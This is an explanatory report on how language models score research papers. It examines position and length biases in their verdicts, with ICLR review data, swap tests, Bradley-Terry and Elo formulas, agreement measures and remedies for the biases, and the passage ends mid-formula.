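# Position and length biases in language models' scores for research papers, and their calibration to human reviewers' scores

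## How language models score papers and how the scores are checked

Researchers and conference organizers use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to score research papers. Some want help with peer review, in which experts judge a paper before a conference or journal publishes it. Others need quick grades for AI-written papers, often because there are too many for a panel of experts to read. In both cases, users tell the model to act as a reviewer, and it reads all or part of a paper and returns a number or a preference. A model in this role is a *model judge*.

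A language model may score a paper higher for reasons unrelated to its merit, such as appearing first in the prompt (position bias) or being longer (length bias). Model scores also tend to be higher than human reviewers' scores and closer together, so a 7 from a model may not mean the same as a 7 from a person. Calibration adjusts model scores to agree with human ones. It requires many papers with public human scores, so most of the evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large annual machine learning conference.

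### Peer review at ICLR

Authors submit papers to ICLR through OpenReview, a website that hosts the papers, the reviews and the discussion. Three to five reviewers usually read each paper. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025), each reviewer writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, then gives numerical scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and confidence, along with an overall numerical rating. Researchers studying model judges mostly try to match the overall rating. Authors answer the reviews in a *rebuttal*, and ICLR asks reviewers to stay open to raising or lowering their ratings.

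An area chair, a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, then reads the reviews and the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection in a written *meta-review*. The ratings inform this recommendation but don't determine it. ICLR's program chairs, who run the selection, say that area chairs must also weigh the authors' response, the discussion and their own assessment. According to ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines*, the program chairs chose not to show area chairs the overall distribution of ratings for the 2025 conference because they did not want anyone fitting decisions to a curve. Senior area chairs compare decisions across area chairs to keep the standard uniform. At ICLR, they also settle hard cases with the program chairs.

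ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions, 76,139 reviews and 5,355 acceptances for its 2026 conference. The acceptance rate was 27.4% of all valid submissions but 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, mainly because authors withdrew 5,042 papers. Researchers who set a model judge's cut-off by the acceptance rate have to specify which rate they used.

ICLR is useful for checking model scores because it publishes its review data, including data for rejected papers, which researchers need to test whether a model judge recognizes weak work. OpenReview displays only the latest version of each rating, so Kargaran and colleagues had to archive the early ones themselves. They found that the mean ICLR 2025 rating rose from 4.78 to 5.15 over the rebuttal. In November 2025, midway through reviewing for the 2026 conference, the program chairs reset all ratings to their pre-discussion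 values after intruders scraped the names of reviewers and authors. The public ratings for 2026 therefore date from before the rebuttal, while those for 2025 date from after it.

### The rating scales

ICLR reviewers choose scores from a short list of numbers. From 2023 to 2025 the options were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026), a 5 on that scale meant that the paper fell just short of acceptance, a 6 that it just cleared the bar, and an 8 that it clearly belonged in the conference. For 2026 the options changed to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where 4 meant what 5 had meant before and 6 kept its meaning. The 2027 scale has four levels, 1 to 4.

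Most studies average the ratings, so the difference between the scales affects their results. If two reviewers place a paper just below the threshold and two place it just above, their ratings average 5.5 on the 2025 scale and 5.0 on the 2026 scale. Anyone who claims that a model scores papers "one point too high" therefore needs to say which year's scale they used.

Researchers' prompts also describe the rating scale differently. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li et al., 2026) restricts the model to the six scores used at ICLR 2025 but labels 6 "Accept (threshold for acceptance)" and 8 "Strong Accept", which is more favorable than the conference's own wording. Other studies use a plain 1-to-10 scale. Some of the difference between a model's 6 and a reviewer's 6 could therefore come from the prompt's wording rather than the model's judgment.

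### Three scoring formats

*Direct scoring* takes one paper and returns one number. Huang and Zhou (2026) use a version of it in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*. Their prompt tells the model to act as an experienced ICLR reviewer and gives it the paper's title and abstract, five score bands (1–2 strong reject, 3–4 reject, 5–6 borderline, 7–8 accept, 9–10 strong accept) and four criteria (novelty, technical quality, clarity and significance). The model writes two or three sentences of reasoning and then a score. One of their examples is a rejected paper on charting the history of a research field with word embeddings. All three human reviewers had rated it 1, but GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024, described the approach as novel and timely and gave the paper a 7.

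Direct scoring can use much more of the paper than that. Li and colleagues upload the whole text. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. Their prompt reproduces the conference's reviewing steps and 2026 scale, and requires a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions along with the rating. They removed decision notices from the PDFs and switched off web search so the models could not look up the outcome.

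In *group scoring*, the model receives several papers in one prompt and scores each of them. Huang and Zhou use groups of five and ask for exact scores "based on comparative evaluation", on the same 1 to 10 scale. A paper's score can depend on which other papers are in its group. The word-embedding paper got a 7 when reviewers had rated all five papers in its group close to 1, and 5, 4 and 5 in three runs with randomly drawn groups. This is only one paper, but it shows why researchers should randomize the groups.

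In *pairwise comparison* the model sees two papers, A and B, and picks the better one. Huang and Zhou also allow a tie. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, force a choice, and they give the model the title, abstract, captions and main text extracted from each paper. The answer contains no number, so there is no score to inflate. The drawback is the number of possible comparisons, since 232 papers form 26,796 pairs and the 7,158 ICLR 2024 papers that Zhang and colleagues ranked form about 25.6 million. They sampled fewer than 2% of the pairs. With around a thousand comparisons, the papers at the top of their ranking had about as many citations as a random selection. The top papers' citations rose steadily until about a hundred thousand comparisons, then began to level off.

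### From comparisons to scores

A list of wins and losses still has to become one score per paper. Zhang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each paper *i* a hidden quality β<sub>i</sub> and assumes that the judge prefers paper *i* to paper *j* with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}}$$

Two papers of equal quality each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the better paper a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the qualities that make the observed results most probable. In symbols, the fit maximizes

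$$\sum \left[\, y \log p_{ij} + (1-y)\log(1-p_{ij}) \,\right]$$

over all the comparisons made, where *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability above and *y* is 1 if paper *i* won and 0 if it lost. A win over a strong paper raises a paper's estimate more than a win over a weak one.

The formula uses only the differences between papers' qualities, so adding 3 to every β leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons can therefore rank a pool of papers, but they cannot determine the acceptance threshold, which someone has to set using other information.

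Elo ratings, which come from chess, serve a similar purpose but are updated after each comparison. When paper A is compared with paper B, A's rating *R*<sub>A</sub> changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *E* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>) is the expected result. Huang and Zhou use *K* = 32, so beating an equally rated opponent adds 16 points. Unlike a Bradley-Terry fit to the same comparisons, the final Elo ratings depend on the order of the results. Huang and Zhou then rescale the ratings so that the lowest becomes 1 and the highest 10. This pulls the average towards the middle of the scale however well the model judged, so a low average for Elo scores is weak evidence of sound judgment.

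### Measuring agreement

Studies in this area often use four measures, which can give very different results for the same model judge. The ten papers below are invented, and a rating of 6 or more counts as acceptance, whether it comes from the model or the human reviewers.

| Paper | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reviewer rating | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
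| Model score | 8.3 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Reviewers' verdict | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Model's verdict | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject |

*Rank correlation* (Spearman's rho) compares the two orderings and runs from −1, when one is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when they match. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of papers and *d* is the difference between a paper's two ranks. The model swaps A with B and D with E, so four papers are each off by one rank and Σ*d*² is 4. Rho is therefore 1 − 24/990, or 0.98.

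*AUC* (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper outscores a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. In the example, four accepted and six rejected papers make 24 pairs, and the model puts only one pair, D and E, in the wrong order, so the AUC is 23/24, or about 0.96.

The judge matches the reviewers' verdict on only five papers out of ten, while a rule that rejected every paper would match on six. It does very well on these two measures even though it accepts nine papers out of ten.

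*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement, then divides the remainder by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Reviewers accept 40% of the papers and the model accepts 90%, so they would agree on 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of them by chance. They actually agree on 50%, which gives a kappa of (0.50 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42) = 0.14. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the shares of accepted papers (4 of 4) and rejected papers (1 of 6) that the model gets right, which is 0.58. A model that rejected every paper would have a kappa of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

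With a cut-off of 7.5 instead of 6 and the same scores, the model accepts A, B, C and E and agrees with the reviewers on eight papers. Kappa rises to 0.58 and balanced accuracy to 0.79, while rho and AUC stay the same. The model had already ranked the papers in nearly the right order, but its scores were too high for the original cut-off.

Real data show the same split, though the scores order papers much less accurately. On 232 papers, Huang and Zhou found nearly the same AUC for direct scoring by GPT-4o-mini (0.682) and for Elo (0.672). With the cut-off at 6, kappa was 0.034 for direct scoring and 0.267 for Elo. Their percentages imply that direct scoring accepted 226 of the 232 papers, including 134 of the 140 that reviewers had rated below 6, for a balanced accuracy of 0.52.

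Newer models do not all behave this way. In the 2026 test by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers a median score of 4, below the line, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them a median of 6.

### The design of Huang and Zhou's experiment

Huang and Zhou ran the broadest of these comparisons, testing five methods: direct scoring, group scoring, Elo, anchor rating and a Swiss tournament. *Anchor rating* is direct scoring with three ICLR 2024 papers on similar topics, and their known average scores, added to the prompt. A *Swiss tournament* compares papers in pairs over eight rounds, matching papers with similar records.

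Huang and Zhou chose the 232 papers from ICLR 2025 to spread them evenly over the score range. They took 30 papers from each score bin from 2 to 8 and all 22 available papers from bins 1, 9 and 10. The target is each paper's mean reviewer rating, and a mean of 6 or more counts as an accept. This rule approximates the area chair's decision fairly well, matching the recorded outcome for 87.8% of the 8,655 ICLR 2025 submissions that authors did not withdraw.

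An even spread makes the task easier than real screening because it includes many papers that are plainly bad or plainly excellent. Among all scored submissions, 61.4% average between 5 and 7, close to the line. So Huang and Zhou reran direct scoring, Elo and the Swiss tournament on all 11,513 of them, for about $30 in total. Elo's kappa fell from 0.267 to 0.076, although the share of papers above the line hardly changed (39.7% against 40.5%). The figures from the small sample are useful for comparing methods, but they poorly predict how often a model judge would be right at a conference.

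GPT-4o-mini produced the main results and all of the large rerun. Two models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, repeated the five methods on only the 232 papers. They used shortened prompts for every method except direct scoring, so differences between models on the other four methods may be partly due to the prompts.

The main results also rest on titles and abstracts alone. When Huang and Zhou added summaries of 200 to 300 words that GPT-4o-mini had written from the full text, agreement with reviewers got worse. Averaged over the five methods, rank correlation was 0.334 with abstracts only and 0.180 or less with either kind of summary. They never had a model score the full paper. An abstract contains a paper's claims but very little of the evidence for them, so a model that reads nothing else has few ways to detect a weak paper.

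## How presentation order shifts a model's judgment

When a model judge compares two papers, their order in the prompt can by itself change its answer. Researchers check for this with a *swap test*. They ask the judge which paper is better, then swap the papers and ask again with an otherwise identical prompt. A judge that considered only merit would pick the same paper both times.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, ran an early test of order effects on chatbot answers to 80 questions. GPT-4 compared answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT. Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of the 80 questions, even though the prompt told it not to let the order affect its judgment. ChatGPT, as the judge, tended to favour the second answer instead, and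 its verdict changed on 66 questions.

### Reversals, changed ties and noise

If the judge has to name a winner, it can pick the same paper twice or the same slot twice. Picking the same slot twice means picking a different paper each time. That is a *reversal*, and the *flip rate* is the share of pairs with a reversal. Many prompts also allow a tie, which adds further outcomes. For two papers X and Y:

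| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | consistent preference (likewise Y and Y) |
| X | Y | reversal, first slot twice |
| Y | X | reversal, second slot twice |
| X or Y | tie | changed tie (likewise the other way round) |
| tie | tie | stable tie |

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, count reversals separately from changes between a tie and a winner for judges of news summaries. In one prompt layout, GPT-5-mini reversed its verdict on 27.1% of pairs when it had to choose a winner. When it could also answer "equal", reversals fell to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other, so its verdict changed on 39.2% of pairs. Whether the tie option made this judge more consistent therefore depends on whether one counts changes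 involving ties. Wang and colleagues do count them, so their 37 out of 80 is not a rate of reversals alone.

A model can reverse its verdict by chance when the order is swapped, even without position bias, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. A judge that tossed a coin each time would pick the first slot twice on a quarter of pairs and the second slot twice on another quarter, so it would reverse itself on half of all pairs. Position bias makes those two shares unequal. In one of Zarei and colleagues' set-ups, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the summary shown first both times on 52% of pairs and the summary shown second both times on 1%.

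### A position term for the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model can absorb position bias with one extra number. Let *b* be the advantage of the first slot, measured on the same scale as the papers' qualities β. The chance that the judge prefers paper *i* to paper *j* then depends on the order:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid i \text{ first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j+b)}}$$

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid i \text{ second}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j-b)}}$$

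A positive *b* favors the first paper, and a negative *b* favors the second. When *b* is 0, the model reduces to the original one.

Suppose paper *i* is better by 0.3 and the position bias *b* is 0.4. Without the bias, paper *i* would win 57.4% of the time. When it comes first, its effective lead is 0.7 and it wins 67% of the time. When it comes second, its effective lead is −0.1 and it wins 47% of the time, so the judge picks the weaker paper more often. The average over both orders is 57.2%, almost the same as the unbiased rate.

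Averaging works less well when the bias is strong. If *b* were 2, the better paper would win 91% of the time when shown first and 15% when shown second, for an average of 53%. It would still win more often than not, but by a smaller margin, so it would take more comparisons to tell the papers apart.

The flip rate turns out to be a poor measure of *b*. Treat the two verdicts on a pair as independent draws from the formulas above. With a gap of 0.3 and *b* = 0.4, the judge picks the first slot twice on 35% of tries (0.668 × 0.525) and the second slot twice on 16% (0.332 × 0.475), which makes a flip rate of 51%. With no position bias at all, the flip rate would still be 49%, because the papers are so close that the judge is nearly guessing. The imbalance between 35% and 16% is far more informative. In this model the ratio of the two shares is *e*<sup>2*b*</sup> whatever the gap between the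 papers, since the gap cancels out. A forced-choice swap test therefore gives a direct estimate:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{share of pairs with the first slot picked twice}}{\text{share of pairs with the second slot picked twice}}$$

In the example this is ½ ln(0.351/0.158), which returns 0.40.

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fits a term of the same form for the length of research proposals. None of the studies discussed here fits such a term for the position of research papers, so the size of *b* for papers is still unknown.

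### How often verdicts on research change

Ideation Arena includes a swap test with eleven model judges, on research proposals rather than finished papers. Chen and colleagues gave 14 language models and ten research agents (five designs, each built on two different models) the titles and abstracts of the works that a real paper cites, and asked each system to propose a new method. Then 105 computer science researchers compared the proposals in pairs without knowing which system had written them. They judged overall quality and four narrower criteria, and could pick a winner, declare a tie or call both proposals bad. This produced more than 6,000 human-judged comparisons.

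The platform assigned proposals to slots A and B at random, so the human verdicts also show whether the experts favored a slot. The experts hardly favored either slot on overall quality, where A won 44.4% of the time and B won 45.0%. The largest gap was on specificity, where B won 44.1% of the time and A won 41.1%.

Chen and colleagues then ran each model judge on 500 comparisons in both orders. In the table, accuracy means agreement with the experts on overall quality, with half credit where the experts declared a tie.

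| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 92.5% | 66.9% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.1% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.6% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 (Thinking) | 83.8% | 70.2% | 70.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.2% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
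| OpenAI o3 | 77.8% | 63.5% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.3% | 67.8% | 67.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 70.6% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 62.6% | 60.9% |

Order changed 55% of the verdicts from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, compared with 7% to 29% of the other judges' verdicts. GPT-4o's results therefore overstate position bias in the 2025 models above it. These percentages include changes to or from a tie, which Chen and colleagues don't separate from reversals, so GPT-4o could have reversed its preference in well under 55% of cases.

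The two accuracy columns are nearly identical, even for GPT-4o, but comparing them can't detect position bias. The experts preferred each slot about equally often, so a judge that always picked slot A would score about 50% in either order, even though swapping the order would change which proposal it picked in every pair. Position bias raises accuracy on pairs where the better proposal is in the favored slot and lowers it on the others. Swapping every pair exchanges these two groups, so overall accuracy stays about the same.

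A judge that gives the same verdict when the proposals are swapped can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always picked the longer proposal would pass every swap test. Qwen3-Max changed its verdict least often but agreed with the experts less than Kimi K2 did.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), models read the titles and abstracts of two finished papers and predict which has more citations. An answer counts as correct only if it is right in both orders. Among the newer models tested, GPT-5.4 was correct on 81.6% of 1,000 pairs and GLM-5.1 on 76.4%. These figures are lower bounds on how often each model chose the same paper in both orders, since a model can also choose the wrong paper both times.

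Small models did far worse. On 611 pairs of ICLR submissions, where the correct answer was the paper with the higher review score, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 chose correctly in both orders for 1.6% of pairs, compared with 58.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Random guessing would produce about 25%, because the judge has to guess right twice. A result so far below chance suggests that the smaller model kept picking the same position, although unusable answers would also lower the figure.

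The news summaries produced more reversals. When the models had to pick one summary from each pair, Zarei and colleagues found flip rates from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). Both summaries in a pair covered the same article, and the researchers had trimmed them to nearly equal length. The models therefore had few differences to judge by, so these rates don't carry over to papers.

In the summary study, DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favored the first summary when the news article was at the top of the prompt, but favored the second when the article was at the bottom. By the formula above, moving the article changed *b* from about 2.0 to about −0.6. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. A value of *b* measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model.

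### Close pairs and lopsided pairs

Position should matter most when two papers are close in quality, even if the position term is no larger for close pairs. With *b* = 0.4, the predicted flip rate is 51% for a quality gap of 0.3 and 10% for a gap of 3. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers, which flipped often when the answers' scores were within a point and were fairly stable when the scores were 3 or more apart.

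For papers, the evidence is much weaker. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, paired papers submitted to 46 conferences, choosing pairs whose review scores differed by more than one standard deviation, partly to keep position bias small. They had a language model propose 20 possible reasons for differences in scores, such as weaker theory or an unclear link to earlier work, and then judge whether each reason fitted a given pair, rather than which paper was better overall. Its answers agreed across randomized positions 77% of the time.

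Bao and colleagues then tested whether a wider gap in review scores made the answers more stable. For each of 5,000 pairs, they calculated the share of the 20 answers that stayed the same after a swap. The fitted line starts at 74% and rises by about one percentage point for each additional point in the score gap. The slope is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in consistency.

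The design probably flattens that line. Bao and colleagues had left out the closest pairs, where Wang and colleagues found the most changes. Also, two papers with very different overall ratings can be almost equal in how well they explore failure cases, for example, so a wide gap in ratings doesn't guarantee an easy question. Still, this result gives little support for swapping only the pairs with similar review scores and trusting the rest.

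### How position bias reaches a ranking

Position bias can add up when a judge's comparisons are combined into a ranking. In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights, to compare the titles and abstracts of 634 ICLR 2025 submissions. They sampled about 10,000 pairs, 5% of those possible, and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to the verdicts. Papers with lower identification numbers tended to rank higher.

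The likely cause is how they built the pairs. Their sampling algorithm writes each pair with the lower-numbered paper first. If the prompts keep that order, the lowest-numbered paper always comes first, the highest-numbered paper always comes second, and a paper in the middle of the list comes first about half the time. A judge that favors the first slot then repeatedly gives low-numbered papers an advantage, which a Bradley-Terry fit without a position term would count as quality. With *b* = 0.4 and papers of identical merit, the fit would place the first and last papers on the list about 0.8 apart, and so predict that the first would beat the last 69% of the time.

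Zheng and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of papers with known review scores, and the link between identification number and rank was no longer significant. They conclude that training made the model's judgments less dependent on position. That may be right, but the link could also have weakened without any change in the position bias. Training raised the rank correlation with reviewers' scores from 0.08 to 0.41. When a model gets better at telling good papers from weak ones, its quality estimates spread further apart, so a bias of the same size affects the ranking less. A swap test before and after training could distinguish the two explanations, but Zheng and colleagues didn't run one. Shuffling the order within each pair would also have broken the link, without any training.

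### Position in group scoring

Presentation order also affects scores when a model rates papers in groups. Huang and Zhou tested GPT-4o-mini on ICLR 2025 papers in groups of five. Papers nearer the top of the prompt got higher scores, even after the researchers randomized both the groups and the order within them. The correlation between a paper's position and its score ranged from −0.217 to −0.327 in the randomized runs, with a mean of −0.279 over all seven runs.

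The correlation of −0.279 between a paper's position in the prompt and its score is large for something unrelated to the papers. If scores fall steadily down the list, this correlation means that each step down lowers a paper's score by about 0.2 standard deviations, so the fifth paper scores about 0.8 standard deviations lower than it would have in first place. In the three randomized runs that Huang and Zhou used for their main results, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.278 to 0.343 with the reviewers' ratings. Position therefore predicted the model's scores almost as well as the reviewers' ratings did.

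Randomizing the order of papers doesn't remove the order effect from a single run. It prevents the same papers from benefiting every time, which helps only if someone averages several runs. Huang and Zhou averaged three runs, and the result had a correlation of 0.388 with reviewers' scores, higher than any single run. The improvement could come from varying each paper's position, varying the papers presented with it, or averaging out the model's own randomness, and their design can't separate these.

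Rotation would balance the places exactly. Each group of five papers would go through five prompts, with every paper moving along one place each time, so that each paper appears in every place once. This takes five calls per group instead of one, or one call per paper, the same as direct scoring. An option that takes fewer calls is to average the scores given in each place across all groups and subtract the differences between places. Because papers are placed at random, a consistent difference between places must come from position. Huang and Zhou report neither correction. They tested the effect only on GPT-4o-mini, so their work doesn't show how large it is for newer models.

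Direct scoring shows the judge a single paper, so there is no order of papers, but the prompt still presents the scoring criteria and the manuscript's sections in some order. Huang and Zhou, for example, always list novelty first among their criteria and significance last. None of the studies discussed here shuffled the criteria or the sections, so they provide no evidence on whether either order changes a paper's score.

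### What the remedies cost and what they leave

| Remedy for pairwise comparison | Extra cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random or balanced order | none | bias in each verdict, which evens out over many comparisons |
| Position term | none, if the order varies and someone records it | errors where the bias differs between pairs |
| Swapping and averaging | twice as many calls | win rates closer to 50% when the bias is strong |
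| Keeping only consistent verdicts | twice as many calls | missing verdicts, probably on close pairs |
| Training | labelled pairs and a training run | an unknown amount of position bias |

Randomizing the order within each pair requires no extra comparisons, and there is no good reason to skip it. When comparisons are few, though, some papers will still appear in one slot much more often than the other. Huang and Zhou's Elo ratings for 232 papers used an average of ten comparisons per paper. With ten randomly ordered comparisons each, about one paper in nine would land in the same slot eight or more times. A researcher can avoid this, also without extra comparisons, by arranging the pairs so that each paper comes first in half of its comparisons.

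A position term corrects for any imbalance that remains and, unlike averaging, doesn't shrink the differences between papers. Estimating it requires variation in the order and a record of the individual verdicts. If the lower-numbered paper always comes first, as in the pairs that Zheng and colleagues' algorithm produces, the effect of position is hard to separate from that of quality. Huang and Zhou kept only the final Elo ratings, so nobody can now estimate *b* from their comparisons. The news-summary result suggests refitting *b* for every new model or prompt.

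Judging every pair in both orders doubles the cost, and some of the benefit comes from the extra evaluation rather than the swap. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by using six evaluations per pair in both conditions. GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 60.9% of questions when all six used the same order and on 62.5% when three used each order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. With only 80 questions, these gains amount to between one and three questions. Going from one evaluation to six in the same order helped GPT-4 more, raising its agreement from 56.5% to 60.9%.

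In a large pool, it may be better to use the second call to compare a paper with a new opponent than to repeat the same pair in reverse order. Zhang and colleagues' ranking improved as they added comparisons. Each new comparison gives information about another pair, and if the order is random, position effects roughly cancel across a paper's opponents.

The strictest approach is to keep only the verdicts that stay the same in both orders, and these may well be more accurate than average. If all of GPT-4o's changed verdicts in Ideation Arena were reversals, it would have been right in one order and wrong in the other on each changed pair. Its overall accuracy of 62% would then imply that it agreed with the experts on about 76% of the pairs where its verdict held. But this approach would discard more than half of the verdicts. For conference papers, the discarded pairs could be concentrated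 near the acceptance line, where the ranking matters most, because most ICLR submissions have ratings close to that line and close pairs are the most likely to flip. Counting a reversal as a tie keeps those pairs in the ranking and gives each paper half a win, which is equivalent to averaging the two orders.

Training a model to compare papers can reduce position bias, but the work has to be done up front. Tong and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on pairs of papers with known citation counts, and the share of ICLR pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 1.6% to 73.7%. Much of its position bias must have gone, because a model that usually picked the same position could not score that high. The remaining 26% includes pairs where it chose a different paper when the order changed and pairs it got wrong both times. Qwen3-30B, a larger and newer model, scored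 76.8% on the same pairs without this training, so choosing a better model can help as much as training a weak one.

For ranking a pool of papers, balanced order with a fitted *b* gives the most accuracy per model call. Swapping a sample of the pairs is still worthwhile because it shows how large the bias is for the model and prompt in use. A sample of 500 pairs is enough to measure a consistency of 80% to within about 3.5 percentage points. When only two papers are being compared, there are no other comparisons to even out the bias, so the extra call to swap them is worthwhile.

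## How text length shifts a model's score

Researchers use "length bias" for three separate effects: a model judge may score long manuscripts higher than short ones, a model judge may pick the longer of two research proposals, and people who grade peer reviews may rate long reviews above short ones. Only the first directly changes a finished paper's score, and the evidence for it is the weakest of the three.

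### Long manuscripts and high scores

In *MMReview*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on 240 papers from 17 research fields. The papers came from ICLR, NeurIPS (another large machine learning conference) and the journal *Nature Communications*. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave 176 of the papers an overall score from 1 to 10. They read only the text in some runs and an image of every page in others. Average scores rose with the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and with the number of page images. In several length ranges, the human ratings did not follow the same pattern. Gao and colleagues chart the average scores but do not estimate how much they rise with each extra page.

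Ye, Pang and colleagues had already found a similar trend in *Are We There Yet?* (2024), using an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They ran each of three review systems on 1,000 ICLR 2024 papers: LLM Review, AgentReview and the reviewing part of AI Scientist, a program that also writes papers. A second model, trained on ICLR reviews, turned the written reviews into ratings. When they sorted the papers into six groups by token count, the share of positive ratings rose with length, most clearly for LLM Review and AI Scientist.

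A small shift in the average rating can look large when reported as a change in the share of positive ratings. LLM Review's ratings averaged 5.34, and ratings of 6 or more counted as positive. If every rating were a 5 or a 6, raising the average by 0.1 would raise the share by ten percentage points.

Another experiment by Ye and colleagues gives a rough idea of the effect's size. They showed each system only part of a paper and compared the average rating with the one for the whole paper.

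| Text supplied | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

Including the text after the introduction raised scores by 0.05 to 0.23 points. If the whole paper is five times as long as its opening and the entire increase came from length, doubling the text would add about 0.1 points in LLM Review and less than 0.03 in the other two. An increase of 0.1 points is small, but enough to visibly raise LLM Review's share of positive ratings. The true length effect could be larger, because the rest of a paper can also expose weak evidence, which would lower the score and partly offset the effect of length.

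### Separating length from merit

Neither trend proves bias, because longer papers may be better. Extra pages often contain more experiments, fuller proofs or more careful checks, and a judge that considered only merit would reward those too. In the MMReview sample, length could also be a proxy for research field or venue.

Human ratings offer a partial control. For paper *i*, let *m*<sub>i</sub> be the model's score, *h*<sub>i</sub> the mean human rating and *L*<sub>i</sub> the number of tokens. The regression is

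$$m_i = a + c\,h_i + \lambda \ln L_i + e_i$$

where *a* is a constant and *e*<sub>i</sub> is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The coefficient λ compares papers with the same human rating. If one of them is twice as long, the regression predicts that the model will score it 0.69λ points higher, since ln 2 is 0.69. With λ = 0.5, that would be about a third of a point. The logarithm makes the step from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens count as much as the step from 10,000 to 20,000. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues fit this regression, though both had the scores, ratings and lengths that it needs.

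A positive λ means that the model rewards length more than the reviewers did, but not necessarily more than it should. Reviewers may have their own preference for long or short papers, and they may have read less of each paper than the model. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, another machine learning conference, expected its 2026 reviewers to read the body of each paper but not necessarily the appendices. If a model raises a paper's score because the appendix contains many sound experiments, λ goes up even though the higher score is justified.

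Noise in the human ratings can also inflate the estimated effect of length, because the mean of three or four ratings is only a rough measure of merit. If long papers tend to be better, then among papers with the same rating, the longer ones will still be slightly better on average, because the rating captures only part of the difference. A model that detects this remaining merit will give them higher scores, and the regression will attribute the increase to length.

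The size of this error has a simple formula when the relationships are linear and the noise is unrelated to merit and length. Let *r* be the correlation between merit and log length, and let *k* be the share of the variation in human ratings that reflects merit rather than noise. Suppose a model ignores length completely and adds *s* points for each standard deviation of merit. For each standard deviation of log length, the regression will nevertheless report an effect of

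$$s\,\frac{r(1-k)}{1-k r^2}$$

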